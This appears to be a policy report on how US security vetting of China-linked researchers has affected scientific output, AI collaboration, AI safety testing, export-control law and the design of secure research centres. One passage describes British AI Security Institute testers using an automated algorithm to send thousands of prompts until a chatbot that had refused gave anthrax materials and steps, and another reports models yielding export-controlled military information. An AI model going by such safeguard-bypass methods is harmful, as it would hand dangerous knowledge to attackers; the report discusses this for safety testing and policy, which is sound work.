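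| Flynn and colleagues | 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | 228,139 similar researchers who were not ethnically Chinese | 2013–2019 | 8% fewer papers; 10% higher rate of ceasing to publish |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China who relied on US co-authors | 17,858 who relied on European ones | 2013–2021 | 6% fewer citations; 9% fewer papers in top journals |

### The National Institutes of Health inquiries

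On 20 August 2018 Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote to American universities asking them to investigate foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. NIH later contacted universities about hundreds of scientists. By July 2021 the publicly known cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90% concerned money or activities in China. Some scientists lost their grants or jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation. *Pandora's Box* reports that a later director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers.

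Jia and colleagues examined what happened to the much larger number of life scientists who had worked with someone in China. Almost none of them had been the subject of a known case. Even if the sample included all 214 scientists who had been, they would make up only 0.6% of the China-linked group.

Papers published in 2015–2018 had earned each China-linked scientist an average of about 384 citations per publication year, compared with 147 for papers from 2019–2021. In the comparison group, the average fell from 114 to 48. Both fell steeply because newer papers have had less time to attract citations. The China-linked group's figure fell to 38% of its earlier level and the comparison group's to 42%, a relative loss of about 9% for the China-linked group. After adjusting for ethnicity and earlier productivity, Jia and colleagues put the loss at 10.5%.

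The number of papers hardly changed, so the finding is mainly about citations. The China-linked scientists may have produced less useful work, or other people may have become less willing to cite them, and the study doesn't show which. There is some reason to suspect the second explanation, because Flynn and colleagues found that teams in China cited American papers less from 2016, relative to British ones. Scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues probably had more readers in China, so they would have lost more citations.

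The pandemic is a bigger problem, because China's long border closure would have affected the two groups differently. Jia and colleagues respond that the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depend more on NIH money. Removing papers about Covid did not change the result. The pandemic is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it may have added to the losses in 2020 and 2021.

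Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed the laboratory. Others were still free to work with China but had stopped starting projects there, because any mistake in their paperwork might bring an investigation. Some had relied on Chinese laboratories for equipment, or on Chinese partners to find good doctoral students. These interviews suggest why scientists who were never investigated might produce less, though twelve are too few to show how common such experiences were.

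The funding results are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues counted grants that scientists received, so the 17.5% fall could mean that agencies rejected a larger share of applications or that scientists submitted fewer. Both are plausible, and many Chinese-American scientists had told Xie and colleagues that they were considering avoiding federal grants.

Li and colleagues also found that the affected scientists changed topic more often. Gang Chen, the MIT professor whose prosecution was dropped, moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics, for example. On average, scientists who changed topic lost less funding than those who did not. But changing topic did not protect scientists in the most exposed fields, such as nanotechnology and electronics, or those early in their careers.

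By the end of 2021, 8% of the China-linked group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the comparison group. These departures from research were concentrated in two broad areas: engineering and computing, and mathematics and physics. This is the closest any of the four studies comes to a result about AI, but most people in those areas do not work on AI.

### Researchers with Chinese names

Flynn and colleagues used names to identify ethnically Chinese researchers, whether or not those researchers had worked with anyone in China. They treated 2016 as the start of the tensions and used data only up to 2019, so the pandemic can't have affected their results.

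They estimated that about 5,760 Chinese students who would otherwise have started American science and engineering doctorates between 2016 and 2019 did not do so. Enrolment in China did not rise, but more ethnically Chinese students went to other English-speaking countries. This counts against the idea that better Chinese universities were keeping students at home, at least in those years. Press reports such as Lim (2024) describe the first version of the paper, which put the fall in enrolment at 16% and the fall in output at up to 6%. The 2025 revision puts the fall in enrolment at 15% and the fall in output at 8–11%, depending on how papers are counted.

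The most important result for vetting is that output fell by almost the same amount among ethnically Chinese researchers in America with no visible tie to China as among researchers with such ties. Those without ties had no co-authors, grants or past addresses in China and did not cite research from there, so a check on foreign ties should not have affected them.

Flynn and colleagues conclude that a hostile atmosphere did more damage than any formal policy. They note that the declines began about two years before the NIH letter and the China Initiative, and that visa refusals for Chinese students did not rise sharply in 2016. Doctoral enrolment fell in Republican-leaning states but not in Democratic-leaning ones. Applications followed the same pattern at the two universities that supplied figures, one in each kind of state. This suggests that students were avoiding certain places before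 any official had considered their case.

The early start also raises doubts about this explanation. Students who began a doctorate in autumn 2016 had mostly applied the previous winter, almost a year before Donald Trump won the presidency, and papers published in 2016 mostly report earlier work. Either students reacted very quickly to the campaign, or something else was already reducing the numbers and caused part of the estimated effect.

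### Chinese researchers and their American partners

Aghion and colleagues compared two groups of researchers in China. The affected group had relied heavily on American co-authors and had no European ones, and the reverse was true of the comparison group. Both groups lived through the same lockdowns and border closures, so the pandemic is less likely to have distorted the results than in the study of NIH inquiries.

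After 2018 the affected researchers replaced their American partners with people from elsewhere who had weaker publication records. Their total number of papers fell by only about 1%, barely distinguishable from no change, but citations and papers in top journals fell by more. The declines were largest among the most productive third of researchers. Among researchers whose American partners had usually been the senior author, publications in top journals fell by 23%.

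Flynn and colleagues had found no significant fall in output in China. That is compatible with the result from Aghion's team, because Flynn's team studied people who cited American papers, which they could read without anyone's cooperation. Aghion's team studied people who had written papers with Americans, and followed them for two years longer than Flynn's team did.

The effect on China as a whole is much less certain. Aghion and colleagues calculate that their sample lost about 355 top-journal papers a year, or around 1% of China's output of such papers in 2017. Their estimate for the whole country is 20%, which would mean that Chinese researchers published about 60,000 top-journal papers in 2021 instead of 72,000. They base this estimate on the American share of authorship on China's top-journal papers, which fell from 12% to 7%. They multiply this five-point fall by four because the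 total loss of papers in their sample was about four times the loss of American authorship.

The larger estimate assumes that losing American co-authors hurt every Chinese researcher as much as it hurt those who relied on them most. It also assumes that American policy caused the whole five-point fall, although the American share would have fallen anyway if Chinese researchers were writing more good papers on their own. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that another study with a similar design found a considerably smaller effect on individual researchers.

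### Does AI follow the pattern?

American and Chinese AI researchers worked together more and more for most of the period when officials were becoming more suspicious. Their joint papers quintupled between 2010 and 2021 to 9,660 a year, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). That was more than for any other pair of countries.

Growth then slowed to 2.1% in 2021, the smallest annual rise since 2010, according to a Stanford figure cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). An undated count by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research data, showed a rise of about 3%. The 2026 study found that the share of machine-learning papers with authors from more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024, which it links to less work between China and the United States.

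Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They say international collaboration peaked in 2017–2021 and call the years since 2022 a period of "strategic bifurcation". Marina Zhang, the lead author, also said in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that the joint share had been declining in recent years. Both sources report Zhang's view, so they are not independent evidence.

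The number of internationally co-authored papers can rise while their share of output falls. Across all fields, 26.6% of China's papers, or roughly 110,000, had a foreign co-author in 2018. Scientific American reports that this share had fallen by 7.2% by 2023, mainly because the share written with Americans declined. But China's total output had almost doubled to 759,000 papers. Even if the drop was 7.2 percentage points, about 147,000 of those papers had a foreign co-author, more than in 2018.

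The same arithmetic applies to AI, where China's output has grown enormously. In 2025 China produced 35.9% of the world's AI publications and the United States 12.0%, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). China also leads in citations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Chinese AI researchers now have many more strong potential partners at home, so the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors would probably have fallen even without security measures.

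To allow for each country's size, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compared the number of joint papers each pair of countries wrote with the number expected if partners had matched up at random, given how much each country collaborated overall. Across almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, the United States and China wrote fewer joint papers than expected, and the gap had been widening since the 2000s even as the actual number rose.

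The gap opened more than a decade before the NIH letter, which counts against vetting as the explanation. But random matching is a demanding benchmark, because the expected number of joint papers grew very quickly as both countries' international work grew, and researchers also choose partners by language, distance and personal acquaintance. The data stop in 2021, so they can't show whether the gap widened faster under the later rules.

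### Can any study isolate vetting?

None of the four difference-in-differences studies is specifically about AI, and none separates the effect of vetting from other changes at the time. The study of the NIH inquiries comes closest to doing so, because NIH sent its letter on a known date to a known group of institutions. But the Justice Department launched the China Initiative only ten weeks later, and the State Department shortened visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields the same year. Papers without NIH funding also lost citations, and scientists at universities with publicly known cases did no worse than those elsewhere, so if the inquiries caused the fall, they did so largely by frightening scientists who were not investigated.

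Aghion and colleagues explicitly treat all the American restrictions of 2018 as a single shock. Flynn and colleagues study a broader mixture of policy, political language and public hostility. A further complication for AI is that the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, which gave researchers in both countries another reason to work separately.

AI may also differ from the fields in these studies. Aghion's team found the largest losses in fields such as materials science, energy and pharmacology, where a partner may own equipment that nobody else has. AI researchers can often share everything they need over the internet, so they may find it easier to keep working together or to replace a lost partner. They also publish much of their best work at conferences, so a count of top-journal papers would miss it.

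A better test would compare researchers in similar fields whose funders introduced checks at different times. NSF may have made this possible by planning to review quantum proposals before AI ones. If it published the outcomes, outsiders could check whether collaboration fell earlier in quantum research than in AI. They would still need to allow for other differences between the fields, including separate export controls.

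### Lost papers and security

Supporters of tighter security can reply that they wanted some of these partnerships to end. Joint American and Chinese research in critical technologies peaked in 2019, and *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, treats the fall since then as a sign that security policies are "having an effect". CSIS, a Washington think tank, accepts that reducing China's access to advanced research may be desirable for security regardless of the wider harm, but it wants policymakers to know what American science could lose.

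This is a reasonable argument, and the studies above can't refute it. The data show the same lost paper whether a professor stops studying drone mission planning with a Chinese military university or stops working with a civilian hospital. Xueying Han's finding that restricted institutions appear on a shrinking share of federally funded papers fits the claim that policy reached some of its targets. To show that the policy was well aimed, one would also need to know how much comparable work with unlisted Chinese institutions fell.

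Aghion and colleagues estimate that the loss per affected researcher was similar in both countries, but that more people were exposed in China, where 146,000 researchers had American co-authors in 2018, than in America, where 99,000 had Chinese ones. Supporters who see research as a race might welcome the damage to Chinese science and accept the American losses, but those losses were in the life sciences, where much of the work has no obvious military use and both countries benefit from the results. The fall in output among ethnically Chinese researchers in America who had no ties to China is also hard to defend, because they had no partnerships for the policy to end.

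Paper and citation counts can't show whether security improved, because the most serious losses don't appear in them. The theft of unpublished code leaves no record in these counts, and a professor who ends a secret contract may publish as much as before. If researchers respond to the rules by leaving a Chinese affiliation off their papers, the count of risky partnerships falls even though the partnerships continue.

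Flynn and colleagues suggest that a finer classification of research fields would help governments weigh these losses against the danger. For AI, the classification would need to separate work on military systems from work on general methods, and record whether each lost partner belonged to a listed institution. Officials could then compare the lost partnerships with their investigators' findings about them.

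## What has vetting done to AI safety research?

AI safety research covers how AI systems could cause harm, through accidents, misuse or behaviour their developers did not intend, and how to prevent it. None of the studies of collaboration and output described above measures how vetting has affected this field. The evidence is indirect and consists of legal arguments about who may run certain tests, the practices of government safety bodies, and records of which countries' researchers write papers together.

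Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* describes a review for the British government of more than 9,100 sources on AI security, a field that overlaps with safety. The team sorted the sources by topic and found too little research on how to retire AI models safely, or on how outside suppliers develop and train the models they provide. It didn't examine who worked on each topic, so its results can't show whether vetting caused any of the gaps. A count of published papers would also miss tests whose results a government withholds, which are the tests vetting is most likely to affect.

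### Which safety research is sensitive

Much of AI safety research benefits from wide sharing. Interpretability research, which examines how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, is useful to anyone who builds or checks models, and other groups can find its mistakes only if they can repeat the work. Sharing methods for testing models, usually called evaluations, also helps because countries that test alike can use each other's results. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) adds that testing models in many languages takes people who know those languages and cultures.

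Tests for misuse are different because a successful one gives the tester dangerous information. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The institute can tell other researchers that the safeguards failed without sharing the instructions. Whether to share the algorithm is harder to decide, because it could help both other testers and attackers.

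Even a harmless-looking testing method can improve a rival's models. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers can use this instruction to find out the most a model can do, but Bucknall and colleagues note that developers now build it into some of their models. A test that scores a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to develop that ability measure their progress.

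Some tests need secrecy for reasons unrelated to weapons. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the model will score higher than its abilities warrant. A centre can prevent this by restricting access to the questions, and it has no obvious reason to consider nationality when deciding who gets access.

### When a model's answer is an export

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, former State Department lawyers now at the Law Reform Institute, argue in Just Security that a misuse test can release controlled information to the person running it. They reason that US export law defines controlled information by what it is for, regardless of who or what produced it. If a model's answer contains what someone needs to make a controlled item, the answer may be controlled too. Showing it to a foreign person in the United States is then a deemed export, even if the tester only wanted to know whether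 the model would refuse.

Models learn largely from public text, and the exclusion for published information covers an answer that only repeats what is already public. But Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains. Giving that guidance to one user does not publish it, so the exclusion may not cover it.

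The Law Reform Institute tested whether public AI models produce information controlled by the ITAR, the US military export rules. It worked with a specialist who had previously assessed for the State Department whether items fell under those rules. They asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. Each model produced, for at least one category, information that the ITAR would probably control.

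The institute presents this as a proof of concept. Nobody built anything to check that the answers were accurate. Outsiders can't check the classifications because the institute has not disclosed the categories, in case the list helped people evade the rules. The institute also wants the government to revise the rules. Its finding is still plausible, because expert attempts to defeat a model's safeguards would presumably get more out of it than plain questions did.

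A research centre needs a licence before it releases controlled information to a foreign researcher, but nobody knows what a model will answer until someone asks. Suppose an American university centre is testing an unreleased model, and two postdoctoral researchers, one British and one Chinese, want to ask it how to produce a toxin. If the answer repeats published papers, neither needs a licence. If it contains new information covered by the Commerce Department's rules, the EAR, the British researcher would often not need a licence, because Britain belongs to the Australia Group, 43 countries that work together against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The Chinese researcher probably would need one. If the answer describes an agent modified for military use, the ITAR applies and both would need the State Department's permission. The department's policy is to refuse it for Chinese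 nationals.

Khawam and Schnabel conclude that AI companies may have to keep some employees away from tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers, though not from models in general. Chinese nationals would be most affected. They could still do interpretability research and most kinds of evaluation, so the restriction would affect a small but important part of the field.

A university group could also need an export licence to show the recipe to its own foreign members. A responsible group would leave the recipe out of its paper, and results that researchers withhold can lose the fundamental research exclusion.

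The number of people affected is hard to estimate. Khawam and Schnabel cite a finding that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023. Many of them must be citizens or green-card holders, to whom the deemed-export rule does not apply, and only a few AI researchers run weapons tests. A centre could also let an American read the sensitive answers while foreign colleagues write the testing software. That would make the tests harder to improve, because test designers usually learn what to change by reading the answers.

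The two lawyers give no example of a safety test that a company cancelled or weakened for this reason. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter did keep Anthropic's foreign employees, presumably including some who worked on safety, off two models for a time. But the letter restricted the models themselves, so it doesn't show that companies were already excluding people because of what a model might answer.

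### The biosecurity argument

Khawam and Schnabel had made a similar argument about biology with the law professor Doni Bloomfield in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025). They argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger from them. Permission to share controlled information can take a month or more, while competition pushes AI companies to finish testing within weeks. A company that needs foreign specialists could delay its product, test with Americans only, do less testing, or risk breaking the law.

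The rules could deter Americans too. The EAR forbids US persons to support the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. A tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen might worry that this counts as support. Bloomfield and colleagues think it does not, but they want the Commerce Department to confirm this. Vetting testers couldn't resolve the uncertainty, which is about whether the test itself is allowed.

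Their best evidence that companies find the rules an obstacle is a submission OpenAI made to the White House in October 2025. OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It had direct experience of such testing, but also stood to gain from not having to apply for individual licences.

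Other parts of the argument are weaker than they appear. The foreign specialists Bloomfield and colleagues mention come mainly from Canada, Britain and the EU. To show what such people contribute, they cite a *Science* paper in which researchers at American, Swiss and British institutions exposed and helped to fix a weakness in the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Citizens of these countries can receive many kinds of controlled biological technology under the EAR without a licence. The paper also appeared while the rules were in force, so it shows that international work is valuable but not that the rules prevent it.

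Delays also do not have to recur with every model, because both departments can issue multi-year permissions covering repeated transfers to named people. Another EAR exception allows some sharing with foreign government agencies that work on biodefence with the United States or its allies. It might cover Britain's AI Security Institute, but a centre run by a foreign university could find it harder to qualify.

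The ITAR is stricter. Its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude biological agents, so even a specialist from one of these allies would need permission to see information about an agent modified for military use. The EAR would also remain an obstacle for specialists from outside the Australia Group, including Chinese citizens. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a general authorisation limited to low-risk countries, which would help specialists from the three allies but not necessarily those from outside the Australia Group.

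Export law can also encourage testing. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a company may be responsible for an illegal export if it releases a model that gives controlled information to foreign users. A company that takes this risk seriously has a reason to find out what its model will reveal. The rules could therefore lead to more tests by a narrower group of people, and neither article has the data to show whether that makes testing better or worse overall.

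### What safety bodies publish and whom they hire

Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the AI Security Institute in London and the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) allow a rough comparison. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, while the other two do much of their work in universities.

| Body | Subjects | What it publishes | What is known about hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
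| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Mostly fairness, reliability and harmful content | Joint tests with other countries; an open-source testing tool | Its public accounts mention no clearance or nationality rule |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation | Research and findings on some models; much stays private | Staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies; an American leads the red team |
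| LASR | Security of AI, for defence and commercial purposes | Research insights; no stated policy on what stays internal | An Oxford operations manager needed high clearance; the rules for doctoral students are unclear |

Singapore AISI has less sensitive research to protect than the other two institutes. Its listed projects include testing AI systems for unfair treatment, reducing their false statements and making their decisions easier to explain. Its researchers also use language models to attack other language models, which could produce harmful material, but none of the listed projects is about weapons. Its apparent openness therefore isn't good evidence that a centre testing for biological misuse could hire and publish as openly.

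The British institute does test for such misuse, and it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. It has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

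This suggests that vetting could help safety research, because a company is probably more willing to share an unreleased model with people it trusts to keep secrets. A body that vets its staff may therefore be able to run tests that an open laboratory can't. But the New York Times does not describe the institute's vetting or attribute the institute's access to it. The institute's budget and technical reputation could also explain why Anthropic chose it.

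Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the staff who simulate attacks on AI systems), is American, so the institute evidently doesn't reserve all its sensitive posts for British citizens. His appointment is weak evidence of how a Chinese or Indian applicant would fare, because the United States is one of Britain's closest intelligence allies. It is also easier to employ foreigners on such tests under British export law because it has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule.

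Pay may deter more candidates than vetting does. The institute pays staff below senior leadership at most £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up packages worth millions at AI companies. A shortage of applicants at a government safety body is therefore weak evidence that security checks deter people.

At LASR, commercial interests may also limit what researchers publish. LASR aims to support British commercial advantage as well as national security, and the government works with companies to turn its research into tools with both civilian and military uses. A company might want to keep a result confidential to sell a product, even if no official thought the result was dangerous.

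These organisations differ in subject, budget and purpose, as well as in who they hire. The AI Security Institute would have good reason to withhold instructions for making anthrax even if it vetted nobody. To isolate the effect of vetting, a study would need to compare similar tests by teams with different hiring rules, or tests by the same team before and after its rules changed.

### What rival states could study together

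Bucknall and colleagues asked which safety topics the United States and China could study together without giving away dangerous capabilities. They considered whether joint work might advance AI in general, help a rival more than one's own country, expose secrets about other technologies, or give a partner a chance for sabotage.

Verification research has fared well under vetting. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. The checker needs to confirm only the claim, so the developer can often keep the model itself secret. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty lets countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

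Verification carries some risks. Inspectors at a data centre might learn how its security systems work, and a country that helped design the checking tools could hide a flaw in them that let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. In this case openness would improve security, because each side would have less need to trust the other's engineers.

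Shared protocols also seemed suitable to Bucknall and colleagues, for example a common definition of an AI incident or standards for protecting model weights. These mostly record what both sides already know. They were more cautious about evaluations and about shared computing facilities, which a partner could use for something else. But they thought rivals could safely work together on some evaluations, such as tests for false or biased answers, and on making test results more reliable.

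Their conclusions rest on reasoning about each topic, not on a record of past leaks. They did not try to measure the benefits of sharing, so the safest topics to share may not be the most useful. For instance, a common definition of an incident is easy to agree on, but it would do less to prevent a biological attack than an effective test for dangerous knowledge.

Vetting rules seldom make distinctions this fine. The Pentagon can't normally fund research with a listed Chinese university, whether the subject is drone swarms or a way to label AI-generated pictures. Bucknall and colleagues found that existing guidance for academics covers the subject of research, but rarely the details of a particular technology. A cautious university could easily turn down a verification project for the same reasons it would turn down a weapons project.

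American and Chinese researchers nevertheless continued to work together on AI safety during the China Initiative. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and it was still first in 2022, the last year with complete data. This suggests that the prosecutions did not end such partnerships. But China could have stayed first while the number of joint papers fell, and a large majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-authors. The data also stop before the Pentagon's recent audits and funding bans.

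### Researchers and the US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements on the dialogue, which name no participants and do not mention researchers.

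Earlier that month, sources told Reuters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side (*US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026). One source said the United States had suggested asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. This arrangement would involve company engineers, but not necessarily anyone from a university.

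By November Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials would need technical advice to share these safely, because they range from harmless checks for bias to techniques for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel.

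The May 2024 talks on AI between the United States and China in Geneva show why the choice of people matters. The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. The American side lacks a single institution clearly in charge of evaluating models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

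American and Chinese researchers do meet unofficially. In spring 2026, three American researchers and policy specialists travelled to China to discuss the danger of people losing control of AI (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026, *Ahead of Beijing*). Scientists and policy experts from both countries have also continued to hold private dialogues on that danger and on AI's use in cyberattacks and biology, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

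That centre is on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list. An American professor could discuss AI accidents with its staff without consequence under the Pentagon's matrix, but if the professor co-wrote a paper with them on preventing such accidents, the Pentagon would require mitigation before funding the professor's next project.

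## Can a centre be both secure and open?

A centre that studies how AI models work and also tests them for weapons knowledge produces some results that anyone could safely read and others that could help an attacker. It could turn down all secret work and publish everything. It could exclude citizens of certain countries, or move its sensitive work to a separate closed site. Or it could recruit from anywhere and vet each person according to the harm they could do in their post. It could also combine these approaches.

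### Keep everything unclassified and open

An open centre takes on only work it can publish, and lets anyone it hires join any project. A spy there would see results early and pick up some unwritten know-how, but would learn few lasting secrets. In the United States, the centre also keeps the fundamental research exclusion, so its foreign members need no export licences for the results they help produce.

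MIT runs its campus roughly this way. Its *14.1 Research Policy and Research Support* rules out contract clauses that would jeopardise the research environment, except in rare instances. When a faculty committee reviewed the rules in 2002, the provost had approved no classified or otherwise restricted campus projects since 1975. The committee wanted MIT to keep refusing clauses that let officials check papers for "sensitive" information. Nobody had defined the word, so each contracting officer could interpret it differently. A flat refusal is easy for professors to follow and saves them from negotiating over every grant.

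The committee saw that a project could also become less open without any change to its contract. Some professors felt pressure to make unwritten agreements with sponsors, such as giving them early access to results or listening to their views on which graduate students were suitable. A sponsor who gives such views is vetting students without published criteria or any means of appeal.

The open design fails when the centre needs something it can't share with everyone, such as a company's unreleased model or a working recipe for a toxin. The centre can turn down such work, but it then gives up some of the most useful safety tests. That matters little to an institute like IAIFI, but a body like Britain's AI Security Institute would lose much of its purpose.

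### Exclude people by nationality

On 13 January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, to bar Chinese nationals from all 17 of his department's national laboratories and from their information and technology. Universities run some of these laboratories, including Berkeley Lab. The senators wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses the laboratories to advance AI. According to Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), the department approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting green-card holders.

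The senators gave three reasons why vetting would not be enough. They said that the department's counterintelligence office had too many applicants to check them all, and that checks would miss researchers' links to the Communist Party because China hides those links. They also said that the Chinese government can compel even researchers who don't work for it to hand over what they have learned. In another letter in June, Senator Mike Lee (2026) and Cotton based the last point on China's National Intelligence Law, which they said obliges every Chinese citizen to cooperate with the intelligence services on demand, wherever they live.

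Better background checks can't fully answer the argument about compulsion. A researcher may have a clean record and no wish to help Beijing, and still give in if officials threaten her family. But a naturalised American with parents in China could face the same threat, and anyone can take a bribe. Neither letter gives an example of China compelling a laboratory researcher to reveal information. The danger also depends on what the researcher knows, so a centre can reduce it by limiting her access rather than excluding her.

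The other two reasons are weaker grounds for a ban. The department could manage the number of checks by hiring more investigators or by checking only people in sensitive posts. Hidden ties are a good reason to distrust a clean result, but they don't show that most people with clean results are hiding something.

According to the June letter, Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits to the laboratories in the 2025 fiscal year and held about 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs there. They also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. These figures measure access, and the letter doesn't separate secret work from published science. Lee and Cotton asked whether the department would cap Chinese participation in unclassified research too.

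A bill called the GATE Act would write much of this into law. It would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the laboratories and revoke existing access, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). The energy secretary could make an exception after consulting counterintelligence officials, and would have to tell Congress within 30 days. In August, the Free Beacon predicted broad support from both parties, but in June Senator Mike Lee had complained in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026) that Democrats were blocking the Senate version in committee.

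The exceptions are hard to reconcile with the claim that vetting can't be enough, because officials would have to vet a person before granting an exception. The bill makes more sense as a change of default. Officials would check a few people whom a laboratory badly needs, and the laboratory would have to make the case for each.

Opponents of exclusion stress how much American AI depends on foreigners. According to Just Security, 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. The same article cites a finding that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions, which is hard to reconcile with the Carnegie Endowment's count for 2025, in which 69% worked in China. If the Carnegie count is closer to the truth, a ban would remove fewer people than the 72% figure implies, but the people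 it removed would also find it easier to get good jobs in China.

Just Security would judge people by their contacts and conduct instead. It borrows a test from the ITAR, which lets some foreign organisations share American military technology with employees of other nationalities. The employer must check for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, business ties, or continuing contact with their agents or nationals. An American centre could copy the test, but applied literally it would flag a Chinese researcher for phoning her mother, so reviewers would have to distinguish relatives from officials and business partners. The test also covers only contacts up to the time of the review, so it could clear someone who later comes under pressure.

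A nationality ban is easy to administer, since a passport check settles most cases, but it loses the centre staff and deters applicants. It is also the least fair of the four designs, because nothing a researcher does can change the outcome, and the Dutch Supreme Court ruled against a ban of this kind in 2012. Restrictions on who may take part can also put the fundamental research exclusion in doubt. A ban does not protect the centre from the host country's own citizens, who may hold the posts with the most dangerous access.

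### Separate an open campus from a closed site

MIT can keep its campus open partly because it runs a closed laboratory elsewhere. In 1949 the US Air Force asked the university for help defending against Soviet bombers, which led to the creation of Lincoln Laboratory, now in Lexington, Massachusetts. Lincoln has about 4,500 staff and an annual budget of roughly $1 billion. MIT runs it for no fee, and the Air Force recently renewed the contract for five years with an option for five more, according to MIT News' *MIT Lincoln Laboratory is a workhorse for national security*.

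MIT Lincoln Laboratory holds a Top Secret facility clearance from the Pentagon, and sponsors regularly inspect its security, according to its *Initial New Hire Onboarding Security Guidance* (2019). Only US citizens and other authorised US persons may do research there. MIT's *Working with Lincoln Laboratory* warns professors that this rule can exclude their students and postdoctoral researchers.

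The 2002 committee considered what would happen if MIT moved classified research onto the campus. Department heads would need clearances to judge the quality of their own staff's research. Official review could delay papers about unclassified work because one co-author also did secret work. The government might classify a student's thesis halfway through because it was close to a supervisor's classified project. These problems could arise without anyone behaving badly, and they would affect people who had never wanted to do secret research.

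Professors can still move between the two sites. The committee recommended that MIT hold clearances for faculty who need them and let these professors read secret documents at Lincoln or at Draper, an independent defence laboratory. Getting a clearance could take up to 18 months, so a professor without one could seldom help at short notice. The committee thought these visits benefited the secret work, because secret programmes often get worse when no qualified outsider examines them.

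The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, a centre on MIT's open campus, links the campus with the secure Lincoln Laboratory in Lexington. The Air Force and MIT set it up in 2019 and renewed it in 2024 for five years. Serving officers and enlisted airmen work there with MIT professors, students and Lincoln staff on more than 20 projects. The centre describes its work as fundamental research, and it has released large datasets so that outsiders can compete to solve its problems. Lincoln's engineers can presumably take a published method back to Lexington and try it on secret data, and the students don't need to see that data to write their theses.

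This arrangement has lasted for decades, so it evidently suits both the university and the Pentagon. It shows that a university can do a great deal of classified work without restricting its campus, though its survival isn't evidence of how well it protects secrets.

Few universities could afford a laboratory like MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The University System of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* policy allows a cheaper arrangement. Researchers may use classified information if they keep it off campus and get their own clearances, but any related work on campus must stay open. They therefore need access to a secure building run by another organisation.

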